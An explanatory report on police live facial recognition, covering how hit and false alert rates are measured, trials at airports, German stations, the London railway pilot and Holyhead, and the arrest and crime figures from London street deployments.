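Whether false alerts are divided by faces scanned or by total alerts matters less when false alerts are rare and the system finds many listed people. Police in Western Australia finished a five-month trial in October 2026 with nine false alerts from 1,380,882 faces, which they called an error rate of 0.00065 per cent. Civil Liberties Australia disputed the calculation, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026). Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) divided by the 292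 alerts instead and gave a rate of 3.08 per cent. That rate is almost 5,000 times as high, but it still means about 97 per cent of the alerts were correct. Civil Liberties Australia also complained that police scanned people without any reasonable suspicion, an objection that does not depend on the system's accuracy.

### What the police are supposed to measure

The College of Policing sets out three main metrics. The true recognition rate, or hit rate, is the share of listed people passing the camera whom the system correctly flags. The false alert rate is the number of false alerts divided by the number of people who pass. The College says experience suggests this should be 0.1 per cent or less in most scenarios. Recognition time is the average delay between a listed person passing the camera and the alert. It has to be short because a person walking at an ordinary pace covers about 14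 metres in ten seconds.

The three do not include precision, and a scan can meet the false alert standard while most of its alerts are wrong. At the example station, a false alert rate of exactly 0.1 per cent means six out of seven alerts are false. At Oxford Circus in February 2020, cameras scanned 8,600 faces and produced seven false alerts and one genuine one. The false alert rate was 0.08 per cent, within the College's limit.

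Police can calculate precision from an ordinary deployment if officers establish the identity of each person who triggers an alert. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022) distinguishes a false alert, which the operator rejects after comparing the pictures, from a confirmed false alert, which officers discover by speaking to the person. It divides true alerts in the same way. An unconfirmed true alert rests only on a comparison of two photographs, so a force that counts many of them may overstate its precision. Big Brother Watch reported seeing people in London trigger alerts without being stopped, and said police sometimes still recorded these matches as true.

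Police can't work out the hit rate in the same way, because the register doesn't record misses. Two correct alerts could mean that the system found both of the wanted people who passed, or only two out of ten. Watching the video afterwards would help only if someone could recognise thousands of listed faces in a crowd.

Counting misses therefore requires a seeded test, and the College's version uses a "Blue Watchlist", usually of police officers and staff. In its example, the system recognises nine out of ten, a hit rate of 90 per cent. The example illustrates the definition, but ten passes are far too few to estimate the true hit rate. Nine hits in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 55 to over 99 per cent. With 80 hits in 100 passes, the range narrows to roughly 71 to 87 per cent.

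Mansfield also had to rely on the volunteers to measure false alerts. Nobody knew who the thousands of strangers in the footage were, so Mansfield discarded any matches between them and the custody pictures. In a live scan, an officer can ask a flagged person who they are. This makes real deployments the better source of data on false alerts, though seeded tests are the only practical way to measure misses.

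The College also warns forces against focusing too closely on the hit rate, because lowering the threshold to raise it could produce more false alerts than their staff can manage.

### What alerts mean for the staff

Suppose the cameras at the example station run for 16 hours a day. If 20 wanted people pass through and the false alert rate is 1 in 1,000, staff receive 116 alerts, or one about every eight minutes. At 1 in 6,000 they receive one every half hour, and at 1 in 300,000 one an hour. But passengers don't arrive evenly. If a fifth of them come through in the busiest hour, the system with the 1 in 1,000 rate produces 23 alerts in that hour, when it is also hardest to follow someone through the crowd.

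Operators can dismiss some alerts in seconds, but in the Essex trials they rejected only 16 of the 30 that turned out to be wrong. Of all 42 alerts, they let through 26. If they let through the same proportion of 116 alerts a day, officers would go after about 70 people to find at most 16 genuine matches. Lumley doubted whether police would discard poor matches as carefully in routine work as they did with researchers watching.

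With a better system, staff spend most of their time waiting, because someone has to be close enough to act whether or not an alert comes. Four officers standing by for all 16 hours use 64 officer-hours a day. That is four officer-hours per true alert if there are 16 true alerts a day, and 800 if there is one wanted person every ten days.

Actual workloads vary about as widely. The Metropolitan Police said the Croydon pilot led to one arrest every 35 minutes of scanning. At Manchester Airport, the Greater Manchester Police register lists two alerts in just over six hours on 14 January 2026 and none in six hours the next day. Liang reported that by September the railway pilot had scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the scanning.

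Both extremes are likely to affect how staff respond. Officers who approach the wrong person six times out of seven may start to treat alerts as a nuisance and give up early when the person is hard to catch. Officers who hear nothing for days may not be paying attention when an alert comes, or may trust it too much because they know the system rarely makes a false match. Such trust would be a serious mistake in the last row of the table, where four out of five alerts are wrong.

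Faults like the badly adjusted camera in Cardiff can also go unnoticed during long periods without alerts. Forces could check for them by sending a colleague from the Blue Watchlist past the cameras at unannounced times. If the system raised no alert, or nobody acted on one, the force would find a problem that would otherwise appear in its register as a quiet shift.

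## What have trials in airports and stations found?

At two American airports in 2002, face recognition software picked out volunteers about half the times they passed the cameras. In 2018 the German interior ministry reported a hit rate of more than 80 per cent at a Berlin station. The recent British scans are harder to judge, because the police were looking for real suspects and could not count the ones the software missed. In the largest, British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London stations in six months without finding anyone on their watchlist.

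### Palm Beach and Boston, 2002

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, several American airports tried face recognition at their security checkpoints. At Palm Beach International in Florida, 15 employees played the part of wanted people for four weeks in early 2002, with their photographs included in a list of 250. The system recognised them on 455 of 958 passes, or 47 per cent, according to figures that the American Civil Liberties Union obtained through a public records request. The employees' photographs were recent and good, and they were not trying to hide, but glasses, poor light or a slightly turned head was enough to make the software miss them.

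The system also raised more than 1,000 false alarms, about 36 a day at a checkpoint that some 5,000 passengers used daily, or about one passenger in 140. The list was short, though. By the formula for longer lists, the same software would have flagged about a quarter of all passengers if the list had held 10,000 pictures. The airport decided not to adopt the system.

Logan airport in Boston, where two of the hijacked flights had taken off, tested two competing products for about three months in the same year. Forty employees played the suspects. The systems recognised them 153 times and missed them 96 times, a hit rate of 61 per cent. Logan did not keep either product.

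Both airports had put their cameras at checkpoints, where passengers slow down, pass one at a time and mostly look ahead. A station concourse has none of these advantages, so the airport results gave little reason to expect success there.

### Mainz and Berlin Südkreuz

From October 2006 to January 2007, the Bundeskriminalamt, Germany's federal criminal police office, tested three face recognition products at the main station in Mainz, with cameras aimed at a staircase and escalators. Two hundred commuters volunteered to act as the wanted people. They carried transponders that recorded when they passed, so the office could count every time a product failed to recognise one of them.

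The hit rate was highest in daylight, at about 60 per cent. After dark it fell to between 10 and 20 per cent, and the average was around 30. The office had set the systems to give false alarms for no more than 0.1 per cent of passers-by. With about 23,000 people a day, that meant 23 false alarms a day from each system. The office concluded that the technology was not ready for searches in public places, and its president, Jörg Ziercke, did not recommend using it.

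The 0.1 per cent limit at Mainz is the same as the one in current British police guidance. The main change since then is in how many listed people a system can find within that limit.

Germany's next large trial ran at Berlin Südkreuz, a station with about 90,000 passengers a day, from August 2017 to July 2018. The federal police again tested three products. About 300 volunteers took part in the first half and about 200 in the second, again carrying transponders. The police used good portraits as reference pictures in the first half, then switched to poorer ones taken from video, which are closer to what investigators often have.

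The interior ministry announced in October 2018 an average hit rate above 80 per cent and a false alarm rate below 0.1 per cent. The minister, Horst Seehofer, said the systems had proved themselves impressively and could be used widely.

The Chaos Computer Club, Germany's best-known association of hackers, accused the ministry of making the results look better than they were. The club pointed out that in the first half of the trial, the best single product had recognised volunteers on only about 69 per cent of passes, and the others had done worse. The rate exceeded 80 per cent only when all three products were combined and a match from any one of them counted as a hit.

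Combining products in this way finds more people, because each product misses different ones, but their false alarms also add up. The club put the combined false alarm rate at 0.67 per cent, or about 600 passengers a day at Südkreuz. The police could instead require all three products to agree, which would nearly eliminate false alarms but lose many of the hits. A station could not run a system that had the hit rate of one arrangement and the false alarm rate of the other.

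The ministry had a case too. One product on its own found more than two thirds of volunteers, a large advance on Mainz, and the trial showed that software could recognise people in an ordinary station crowd. But even the ministry's own false alarm figure of 0.1 per cent would mean up to 90 false alarms a day at this one station. Whether that was worthwhile depended on how many wanted people used Südkreuz, which a trial with volunteers could not measure.

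Seehofer's ministry then drafted a law that would have allowed face recognition at 135 stations and 14 airports. In January 2020 he took the provision out of the draft.

### The railway pilot in London

British Transport Police began their pilot of live facial recognition at London Bridge on 11 February 2026. They planned to run it for six months to find out how well the technology worked on the railway, how it affected public safety and how the public responded. They also scanned faces at King's Cross and Liverpool Street, according to Transport for London (2026), the body that runs the Underground.

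British Transport Police said that stations had no room for the vans other forces use, so it mounted cameras that can turn and zoom on the concourses. The NEC software ran at a threshold of 0.64. The force says this is the algorithm that the National Physical Laboratory tested for the London and South Wales forces, so Mansfield's hit rate of 79 per cent at that threshold is a reasonable starting point for estimating its accuracy on the railway.

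The cameras in London stations had scanned over half a million faces by 12 August, when Big Brother Watch (2026) reported that they had produced one alert, a misidentification. The fullest available account of the costs is *В Лондоне провалом завершились испытания системы распознавания лиц на вокзалах* (2026), in which the Russian state newspaper Российская газета summarises a Guardian story. It reports 18 deployments and a total cost of £320,786 for hired equipment and police staffing. That averages about £17,800 and at least 28,000 faces per deployment.

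A British Transport Police spokesperson said in August that no alerts had yet "resulted in a confirmed match" (Jaffer, 2026, *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*). The force said it had set "a deliberately high threshold" to reduce the risk of misidentification.

Officers at these deployments did make 13 arrests, for offences including theft, public order offences and breaches of criminal behaviour orders, which are court orders that restrict what an offender may do. They also found people wanted by other forces, and arrested four. The force excludes all of these from its facial recognition figures because none resulted from a match. This is the right way to count them, because a group of officers on a busy concourse can be expected to make some arrests with or without a camera.

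The force also reported that crime fell during the operations, and attributed this to the wider policing activity and the extra officers. It did not compare these stations with similar ones where officers patrolled without cameras, so it is unclear whether face scanning contributed to the fall.

British Transport Police's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2026) requires the force to consider less intrusive methods before each scan, and lists "increased officer presence" first. It allows scanning only if such methods would not be enough, on the grounds that scanning can reliably identify wanted people as they pass. In the first six months, all arrests resulted from the officers' presence rather than the scanning.

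On 10 August British Transport Police announced that it would extend the pilot to November and alternate between mainline and Underground stations, starting at Victoria the next day. The force's *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations* describes this as the latest step in assessing how the technology performs in a railway setting. The force had promised a full assessment after the pilot, so it decided to expand the scanning before that assessment was available.

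Transport for London explained its decision to join by citing a survey it had commissioned, in which 116 of 150 girls aged 13 to 16 said they had experienced unwanted sexual behaviour on a journey involving public transport in the previous year. It also said that women and girls, when asked what would make them feel safer, had raised the idea of using face recognition to identify offenders. The cameras can address only part of this serious problem. They can recognise a man who is already wanted for an offence or is breaking a court order, but not one who has never been reported or whom the police have not identified.

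Transport for London is also commissioning independent research into how safe people feel at the start and end of the programme. This could show whether passengers find the scanning reassuring, but it won't test whether the cameras can find people.

The totals the press reported in late September cover the first six months and match the count from 12 August, so they include little or no data from the Underground. Low ceilings, narrow passages and sudden crowds from arriving trains could make recognition there either easier or harder.

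### Why did the cameras find nobody?

When a trial produces no correct alerts, either nobody on the watchlist walked through the zone or the system missed those who did. The force's count of alerts is the same in both cases.

If the system's hit rate is *h* and people on the watchlist pass it *W* times in total, the chance that it misses them every time is (1 − *h*)^*W*, assuming the misses are independent. The table gives this chance for four hit rates. The first is Mansfield's figure at the railway's threshold, the second and third are the best and average results from Mainz, and the last represents a system that barely works.

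| Hit rate | 1 pass | 2 passes | 5 passes | 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 21% | 4% | 0.04% | almost 0 |
| 60% | 40% | 16% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 70% | 49% | 17% | 3% |
| 10% | 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |

If the system worked as well as it did in Mansfield's test, probably no more than one or two people on the watchlist were among the half a million faces scanned. If it worked as badly as the average system at Mainz, five could easily have passed undetected.

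The table understates the chance of several misses in a row, because misses are not independent. A badly aimed camera would miss everyone that day. A man who wears a cap and whose custody photograph is old might go unrecognised every morning on his way to work. Even so, it would take a serious and lasting fault to hide dozens of people.

The number of listed people the force should have expected to scan depends on the length of its list, and British Transport Police describe lists of several hundred to a few thousand people. Britain has about 67 million people, so if those on a list of 1,000 used these stations as often as everyone else, 500,000 faces would include seven or eight of theirs. With a hit rate of 79 per cent, the chance of no correct alert would then be about 0.3 per cent. With a list of 300, it would be about 17 per cent, so the absence of a correct alert would not be surprising.

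The expected number should be higher than this, because the force chooses people with some connection to the area or the railway, and its policy requires "realistic prospects" of finding them. As a rough comparison, Greater Manchester Police scanned about 65,700 faces in central Manchester on three days in November 2025 against lists of just under 3,000 and had 12 alerts, none of them false. At that rate, half a million faces would have produced about 90 alerts, or about nine with a list a tenth as long.

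The crowd in a London terminus differs from the crowd on a shopping street, though. Many passengers at King's Cross or Euston come from far away. The same commuters also pass repeatedly, so half a million scans may involve far fewer individuals. People who know the police want them may also avoid stations, where officers and cameras are common even without face recognition.

The scanning also covered very little of the railway. Passengers make more than three million rail journeys a day across Great Britain, and the number of faces scanned in six months was about a sixth of that. A wanted man could have taken the train every day of the pilot without being scanned.

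The threshold explains less than the force's statement implies. The Metropolitan Police used the same threshold of 0.64 in Ilford and had 12 correct alerts in six hours, though with a much longer watchlist. In Mansfield's test, the hit rate was 89 per cent at a threshold of 0.60, with relaxed face detection, and 79 per cent at 0.64. A difference of that size might reduce nine finds to eight, but it couldn't reduce them to none unless the railway's pictures were so poor that nearly all true matches scored just below 0.64.

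The choice of who went on the list probably matters more. British Transport Police explain in their FAQ that during the pilot they use only their own custody pictures and include only people they are looking for themselves. Someone wanted by the Metropolitan Police for robbery could look straight into the camera without causing an alert. This was a real limitation, because four people wanted by other forces were arrested at these operations, but the system had not been given their faces.

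The arrests for breaching criminal behaviour orders are harder to explain, because people under such orders can be on the railway force's list. Perhaps these people were not on it, or officers met them elsewhere in the station. If they were listed and walked through the zone, the system missed them. The force could settle this by comparing the names of those arrested with that day's list before deleting it.

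Fraser Sampson, a former biometrics commissioner for England and Wales, attributed the result to a combination of conditions. According to Российская газета, he said the place, the time of day, the make-up of the watchlist and the likelihood that particular people will be present all have to fit together. He said the technology is known to work, but that using it to catch people on public transport is very different from using it in supermarkets to deter shoplifters and protect staff.

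Sampson's explanation is plausible, and the supermarket comparison is a good one, because a shop looks for people who have come there before and are likely to return, while a terminus serves people from everywhere. But Sampson assumes that the cameras were working properly on the concourses, and the count of alerts can't establish that. The single false alert is only slight evidence that they were, since it shows that at least once the system captured a face, compared it with the list and alerted an officer.

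Seeded tests would be much better evidence, and the force's own documents call for them at the start of a deployment. If volunteers made ten passes at each of the 18 deployments and the system recognised them on 144 of the 180 passes, the true hit rate would lie between about 74 and 85 per cent.

The policy is less clear about where this testing happens. One passage describes volunteers walking through the live zone, while another describes testing at a police site away from the public. A test without a crowd could confirm that the equipment works, but not that it can detect a short person behind a tall one during rush hour.

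Under the policy, the force should also record and report the hit rate, but the list of results to publish after each deployment omits it. The list includes the false alert rate, the threshold, the length of the watchlist and the number of faces. The omission is unfortunate for the force as well as for its critics. If the system recognised volunteers on four passes out of five, the force could show that its cameras worked and that the people it wanted were somewhere else. It would then make sense to change the watchlist or the stations. If the system missed volunteers on most passes, changing stations would not help until engineers had fixed it.

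As a second check, the force could rerun saved video at a lower threshold and have trained staff review the extra matches. If several were people on the watchlist who had scored 0.60 or 0.62, the threshold would be part of the explanation. The force normally deletes its video within 31 days, but its policy allows longer storage for an approved testing programme. It would have to arrange the longer storage beforehand and rebuild the watchlist.

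The pilot's only alert was wrong, and Big Brother Watch called this a "100% fail rate", but one false alert in half a million faces is a very low rate. The force's questions and answers cite a London figure of one error in about 230,000 "recognitions", which must mean faces scanned. At that rate the pilot would have had two false alerts, and somewhat fewer with its shorter lists. The software did well on false alarms, but after six months the pilot has shown no sign of a benefit.

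### Holyhead

The Home Office had more success at the Welsh port of Holyhead, where ferries leave for Dublin. It tested live facial recognition there for immigration enforcement, with South Wales Police and Greater Manchester Police running the scans, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK POC of live facial recognition*. The police used NEC software, again with a threshold of 0.64.

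The figures below combine the entries in the Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025 (accessible)* (2026) with those for a second round of scanning in February. The department added the February entries to *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, although that title mentions only November.

| Dates | Cameras | Watchlist | Faces seen | Correct alerts | False alerts |
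|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–12 November 2025 | 1 | 1,942 | 2,038 | 0 | 0 |
| 27–29 November 2025 | 2 | 4,867–4,868 | 5,474 | 2 | 0 |
| 24–26 February 2026 | 1 | 6,535 | 2,752 | 0 | 0 |

The first correct alert came on the evening of 27 November, during an 11-minute scan of 450 people. The second came the next day, among 2,214 people scanned. Officers spoke to both people flagged, and one encounter ended in an arrest or "disposal", a term that also covers other formal outcomes. As at the London stations, nobody knows how many people on the watchlist the system missed.

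Two correct alerts in some 10,300 faces is about one in 5,100. With so few alerts, the underlying rate is very uncertain and could be as low as one in 42,000. Even at that rate, the railway police would have had about 12 correct alerts in half a million faces.

The results probably differed because the list suited one place better than the other. People in breach of a deportation order or wanted for immigration offences have an obvious reason to cross a border, and a ferry port is one of the few places to do it. Ferry passengers also leave together by a few routes, so one or two cameras can cover most of them. But a listed person in London can use dozens of stations other than the terminus being scanned, and can cross its concourse in several ways.

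Sailings also allow very short scanning sessions. The cameras scanned 2,752 faces in the ten February sessions, which lasted 61 minutes altogether. The busiest session had 653 people in nine minutes, or about 73 a minute. In Mansfield's test the hit rate was lower when more than 70 people a minute came towards the camera, so these short sessions save staff time but may miss some matches.

Biometric Update considered the absence of false alerts more important than the single arrest. The scans met the target false alert rate of 0.1 per cent. But 10,300 faces without a false alert can only rule out rates above about one in 3,400. Confirming that the software does as well at Holyhead as in London would take many more scans.

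Phil Douglas, the head of Border Force, told the Sun that the results showed long waits at the border could be "considerably reduced". The table doesn't support this, because it includes no waiting times and the cameras were looking for a few thousand listed people, not checking every traveller's identity. Face checks at passport control or a boarding gate might well shorten queues, but they are one-to-one comparisons made for a different purpose.

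In the February entries, two sessions on the 25th each list one intervention and one arrest or disposal, although neither had an alert. Officers may have stopped these people for some other reason, or two alerts may be missing from the table. British Transport Police excluded arrests unrelated to an alert from their results. If the Home Office counts them, anyone who adds up its arrests column will attribute three arrests to the cameras when at most one followed an alert.

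### Other stations and airports

Greater Manchester Police have scanned faces at a transport interchange and an airport as well as on the street. At Bolton Interchange on 22 November 2025, they scanned 3,204 faces in just under four hours, compared them with a list of 2,923 and got no alerts. This result means very little, because at the city centre's alert rate that week, a crowd that small would have produced an alert only about half the time. The two scans at Manchester Airport in January were also too small to distinguish a poor location from an ordinary quiet day.

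Networks abroad that continuously scan larger crowds, such as Moscow's metro, do not publish the records needed to calculate a hit rate or a false alert rate. Südkreuz therefore remains the most informative station trial, even though its software is now eight years old. It combined a real crowd with volunteers whose every pass was recorded, which none of the published British station and port results do.

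## What has scanning street crowds achieved for the police?

Between 1 January and 16 October 2026, the Metropolitan Police made 1,496 arrests after face recognition alerts on London's streets. The entries in the force's deployment record add up to 295 deployments, about 4.65 million faces scanned and 17 false alerts. These results are far better than those of the early trials. It is much less clear how many of the arrests officers would have made anyway, or whether the scanning reduced crime.

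### From Cardiff in 2017 to Carnival in 2026

South Wales Police scanned crowds in Cardiff when the city hosted the Champions League final in June 2017. By the force's figures, the system raised 2,470 alerts, of which 2,297, or 93 per cent, were wrong. The force partly blamed poor-quality pictures from other organisations, including Interpol and UEFA, the governing body of European football.

The Metropolitan Police held ten trials between 2016 and 2019, in which only eight of 42 alerts proved correct, and invited Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex to observe. South East Londoner calculated that the share of false alerts in London fell from 87.5 per cent in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025. The improvement is real, but the 2020 figure is a weak baseline because it is the same as seven false alerts out of eight, the result at Oxford Circus that February.

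Face scanning at the Notting Hill Carnival produced 95 false alerts in 2017. On Carnival weekend in 2026, cameras at four places around the area scanned 292,747 faces and raised 221 alerts, of which one was false. Officers made 129 arrests.

Better software explains much of the change. In the 2026 record, there was about one false alert per 270,000 faces, compared with one per 1,000 in the early trials, even though the watchlists are now about six times as long. A false match in any single comparison between a passer-by and a picture is therefore well over a thousand times less likely than it was.

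London's strict threshold of 0.64 also keeps false alerts down but causes more misses. Forces have become more selective about pictures too. The Metropolitan Police mainly uses custody photographs and considers CCTV images too inaccurate for the list, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). Camera placement probably did less to reduce false alerts, since it mainly affects misses.

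### Which London figures are right?

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that the force scanned more than three million faces in 203 deployments from September 2024 to September 2025. The scans produced 2,077 alerts, of which ten (about 0.5 per cent) were false. Officers made 962 arrests, so 46 per cent of alerts led to an arrest.

After the High Court ruled in its favour in April 2026, the force said there had been 12 false alerts in the previous year, again from more than three million faces, according to The Record's *UK court determines police use of live facial recognition legal*. This is consistent with the ten in the annual report, because the 12 are for the calendar year 2025 and the two periods overlap by only about nine months.

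The Metropolitan Police's running total of more than 1,400 arrests using live facial recognition includes some made before September 2024. Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* attributed them all to the year from September 2024 to September 2025.

The deployment record shows that police had scanned 1,700,390 faces in 2026 by 17 April and made 444 arrests. Statewatch's *England* (2026) gives the most misleading figure, 44 arrests from 1.7 million scans in the first four months of the year, which would mean almost 39,000 scans per arrest. Officers had already made 50 arrests by 16 January, so the 44 is almost certainly 444 with a digit missing.

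The record's arrests column appears to count only people whom the system flagged, not others whom officers arrested nearby. In nearly every row, the arrests, other outcomes and cases with no action add up to the number of alerts. The record does have small errors, such as wrong dates and a Bromley deployment with seven alerts that nobody classified as true or false.

Reuters watched a deployment in Victoria in May 2026 and reported that it and a simultaneous one in Tottenham led to six arrests. This matches the record for 11 May, which lists one arrest in Victoria and five in Tottenham.

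The force told Statewatch that its next annual report would appear around October 2026.

### Whom do the police arrest?

According to Biometric Update, 549 of the 962 people arrested in the year to September 2025 were wanted by the courts. Some had missed a hearing, for example, or broken the terms of a sentence. The police already knew who these people were but not where to find them, a problem that a face search can help with.

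More than a quarter of the arrests were of people involved in violence against women and girls, including suspected rapists. Police announcements give most space to such cases. Wilding combined the arrests that forces had publicised with data from freedom of information requests and found that theft was the most common offence. Drug offences and criminal damage were also common, and some arrests were for driving or immigration offences.

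The deployment record can't show how serious the typical case is. When asked about arrests at Carnival, the Metropolitan Police said they did not currently record the type of crime in that record.

There is also little information on what happens after arrest. When the total first passed 1,000 arrests, police had charged or cautioned 773 people, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Arrest landmark for Met officers using Live Facial Recognition*. By October 2025 the figures were more than 1,000 out of 1,400, and by April 2026 they were 1,400 out of 2,100. The proportion has fallen from about three quarters to two thirds, perhaps because arrests have risen quickly and many recent cases are still open.

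A charge is also not a good measure when a court already wants the person, because prosecutors may have charged them long before the camera found them. The force's announcements describe individual prison sentences but give no total for convictions.

Slightly more than half of the alerts in the year to September 2025 did not lead to an arrest, although nearly all identified the right person. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reported an objection from Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Chaggar is right about the numbers. Many of those not wanted for arrest were under court-imposed conditions, and officers stopped them only to check for a breach. Reuters saw police stop two men in Victoria, one of whom was flagged for this reason, and officers let him go after a few questions.

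Such checks sometimes uncover something serious. In Lewisham in July 2025, cameras flagged a registered sex offender whom a court had banned from hiding his internet history. Officers found a private browser on his device, and a court sent him to prison for 20 months. Usually, though, the checks find nothing. At the 2025 Carnival, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions.

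### Why do some places produce more arrests?

The number of faces scanned per arrest varies greatly between places. The table combines the London and Manchester records with the Croydon results in the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026). The Westminster figures come from Westminster Extra's *Commissioner hails cut in homicide rate and use of ‘facial recognition’*, and the Essex figures come from the Guardian, as quoted by Statewatch.

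| Scans | Faces | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notting Hill Carnival, 2026 | 292,747 | 129 | 2,300 |
| Croydon pilot, October 2025 to March 2026 | over 470,000 | 173 | 2,700 |
| All London, January to 16 October 2026 | about 4.65 million | 1,496 | 3,100 |
| Westminster, 2025 | over 1 million | 147 | 6,800 |
| Greater Manchester, October 2025 to 2 July 2026 | about 678,000 | 76 | 8,900 |
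| Essex, 2024 and 2025 | 2.2 million | 117 | 18,800 |

The same police force, using the same software and nearly the same watchlist, can get very different results on different streets. At Walthamstow Central on 18 June 2026, cameras scanned 10,605 faces and raised 20 correct alerts, and officers made 13 arrests. At Oxford Circus on 23 July, cameras scanned almost five times as many faces but raised only 12 alerts, and officers made four arrests. Oxford Circus draws shoppers and tourists from all over the world, few of whom are likely to be on a list of people wanted in London.

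Scanning crowds at sporting events achieved even less. Greater Manchester Police scanned about 114,000 faces at two Manchester United matches and the city's marathon. The system raised six alerts, one of them false, and nobody was arrested.

The number of faces scanned per arrest is only a rough measure, because the count of faces is an estimate and appears to depend on how the cameras are set up. In Wood Green, north London, cameras counted 31,360 faces in just over five hours in March and 4,324 in just under five hours in September. The crowd is unlikely to have shrunk by 86%, and the number of alerts fell only from 22 to 15.

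The watchlist also has a large effect. According to its register, Greater Manchester Police used lists of around 3,000 people in the city centre until 8 December 2025 and at least 8,684 from 12 December. With the longer lists, alerts rose from one per 4,300 faces to one per 1,700, but arrests rose much less, from one per 9,200 faces to one per 6,300.

Outcomes other than arrest increased most, from one per 18,400 faces to one per 3,200. The force apparently added many people to its list that it wanted to check on but had no immediate reason to arrest. There were only 14 arrests before the change, so the increase in arrests is uncertain, but the increase in other outcomes is too large to be chance. A longer list can therefore make a deployment look much more productive when measured by alerts but only slightly more productive when measured by arrests.

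The list also helps explain why scanning on London's streets led to arrests when the railway pilot did not. In seven Metropolitan Police deployments near King's Cross, London Bridge, Paddington and Waterloo, some of them the same kinds of terminus as in the pilot, cameras scanned about 107,000 faces, excluding a protest. They raised 38 correct alerts, or one for every 2,800 faces, which led to 24 arrests. Even crowds made up mostly of rail passengers evidently include people on a list of 18,000.

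At the same rate, scanning half a million faces would produce about 180 correct alerts. A list of 1,000 people would reduce that to ten, and a list of 300 to three. The railway force's shorter lists therefore explain most of the difference. They would explain all of it only if they were near the bottom of the range the force describes, or if the people on them were less likely to use the stations than people on London's list are. The streets beside a station also attract people who never catch a train.

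Police first used live facial recognition at a protest during the Unite the Kingdom march on 16 May 2026. Cameras at King's Cross, on the way to the march, scanned 13,111 people. The system raised three alerts, and officers made three arrests.

### Would officers have made the arrests anyway?

The Metropolitan Police say that people found by the cameras "may otherwise have remained unlawfully at large". This is very likely true of some of them, because ordinary policing had failed to find them for years. In Croydon, the cameras found a woman who had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years in connection with an assault in 2004. At the 2025 Carnival, they found a man the courts had wanted for harassment for almost ten years.

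Other cases are less clear. In January 2026, officers in Croydon stopped a man who had failed to report to a police station the previous October. Without the cameras, they might have found him the next week, or not for years. The force could help clarify this by publishing how long each person had been wanted before the alert. If that were typically two years, most of the arrests would probably not have happened without the cameras, whereas if it were two weeks, the cameras would mainly be bringing arrests forward.

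The watchlist grew by about a tenth, from 16,843 entries on 6 January 2026 to 18,561 on 16 October, while officers made almost 1,500 arrests. Police keep adding new people, and the list might have grown faster without the arrests. But at this pace, the scanning is not reducing the number of people London's police are looking for.

In a witness statement to the High Court, Lindsey Chiswick said that an arrest by traditional methods took 53.9 per cent more officer hours than one using live facial recognition. Chiswick leads the use of the technology for the Metropolitan Police and nationally.

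Wilding asked the force how it had calculated this figure and learned that the calculation left out the cost of the technology and the offences for which people were arrested. Leaving out the offences is the more serious problem, because detectives can take weeks to find a suspected rapist who has changed address, while finding a shoplifter may take one visit. If the cameras mostly catch people who are easy to find, the comparison would make traditional methods look slower than they are at finding similar people.

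A London deployment typically lasts about five hours and leads to about five arrests. With ten officers, as at the Hammersmith van, each arrest takes roughly ten officer-hours. In Croydon, with an arrest every 35 minutes, the same number of officers would spend just under six officer-hours on each. Neither estimate includes the time spent preparing the watchlist or the time officers spend with suspects in custody.

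The cost is harder to estimate, because the Metropolitan Police told Wilding that they did not monitor the cost of these operations. Six other forces, the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council said they had not assessed cost-effectiveness. If a London deployment cost as much as one on the railway, about £17,800, each arrest would cost around £3,500. The London figure is probably lower, because the railway force hired its equipment and the Metropolitan Police have their own vans.

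The best test would compare these arrests with those made by the same officers in the same place without a camera. The railway pilot came close to this by accident, since its officers received no correct alerts and made roughly one arrest per deployment. London's officers made five per deployment. Stations differ from high streets, and the teams may have differed in size, but the gap suggests that most of the London arrests would not have happened that day without the cameras. It doesn't show whether police would have caught the same people later.

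### Did crime fall in Croydon?

The strongest claim that scanning reduces crime comes from Croydon. The police put 15 cameras at two places on the town's main shopping street, North End, and used them in 24 operations between October 2025 and March 2026. Recorded crime in the area was 10.5 per cent lower than in the same months a year earlier, and offences of violence against women and girls were 21 per cent lower.

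The number of arrests in the pilot is slightly uncertain. The force announced 103 arrests from 13 deployments between October and December, according to Inside Croydon's *Met claims 103 arrests during facial recognition camera trial* (2026). The deployment record lists another 12 deployments on North End from January to March, with 89 arrests. The total is therefore 192 arrests from 25 deployments, but the police announced 173 from 24. They may have excluded visits by a van, which the record does not distinguish from deployments of the fixed cameras.

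It is hard to tell whether the cameras caused the fall in crime. The announcement compares Croydon only with its own past, not with similar town centres that had no fixed cameras over the same period. If crime fell by a tenth in those places too, the cameras made no visible difference. The police also chose Croydon because it was a crime hotspot, and unusually high crime often falls the following year whatever anyone does.

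The earlier year is also a flawed baseline, because police vans had often scanned faces on the same street for two years before the pilot. The figures therefore compare one form of scanning with another, and the 10.5 per cent fall is little evidence of the effect of face recognition compared with none. The true effect could be larger or smaller.

Extra policing is another possible explanation. The cameras ran only when officers were on the street, and specialist and neighbourhood teams took part in every operation. Any thief who saw the officers had a reason to stay away, whether or not the cameras could recognise anyone.

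The police made 173 arrests in six months, one for every 35 minutes of scanning, so the cameras ran for about 100 hours, or little more than 2 per cent of the time. Such brief operations could reduce crime across the whole period only by removing people who would have kept offending, or by deterring people on days when the cameras were off. The first is plausible, because 61 per cent of the offences linked to the arrests took place in Croydon, and a few prolific shoplifters can commit a great many thefts. But the force has not shown how many of those arrested were repeat offenders, or how long they stayed off the street.

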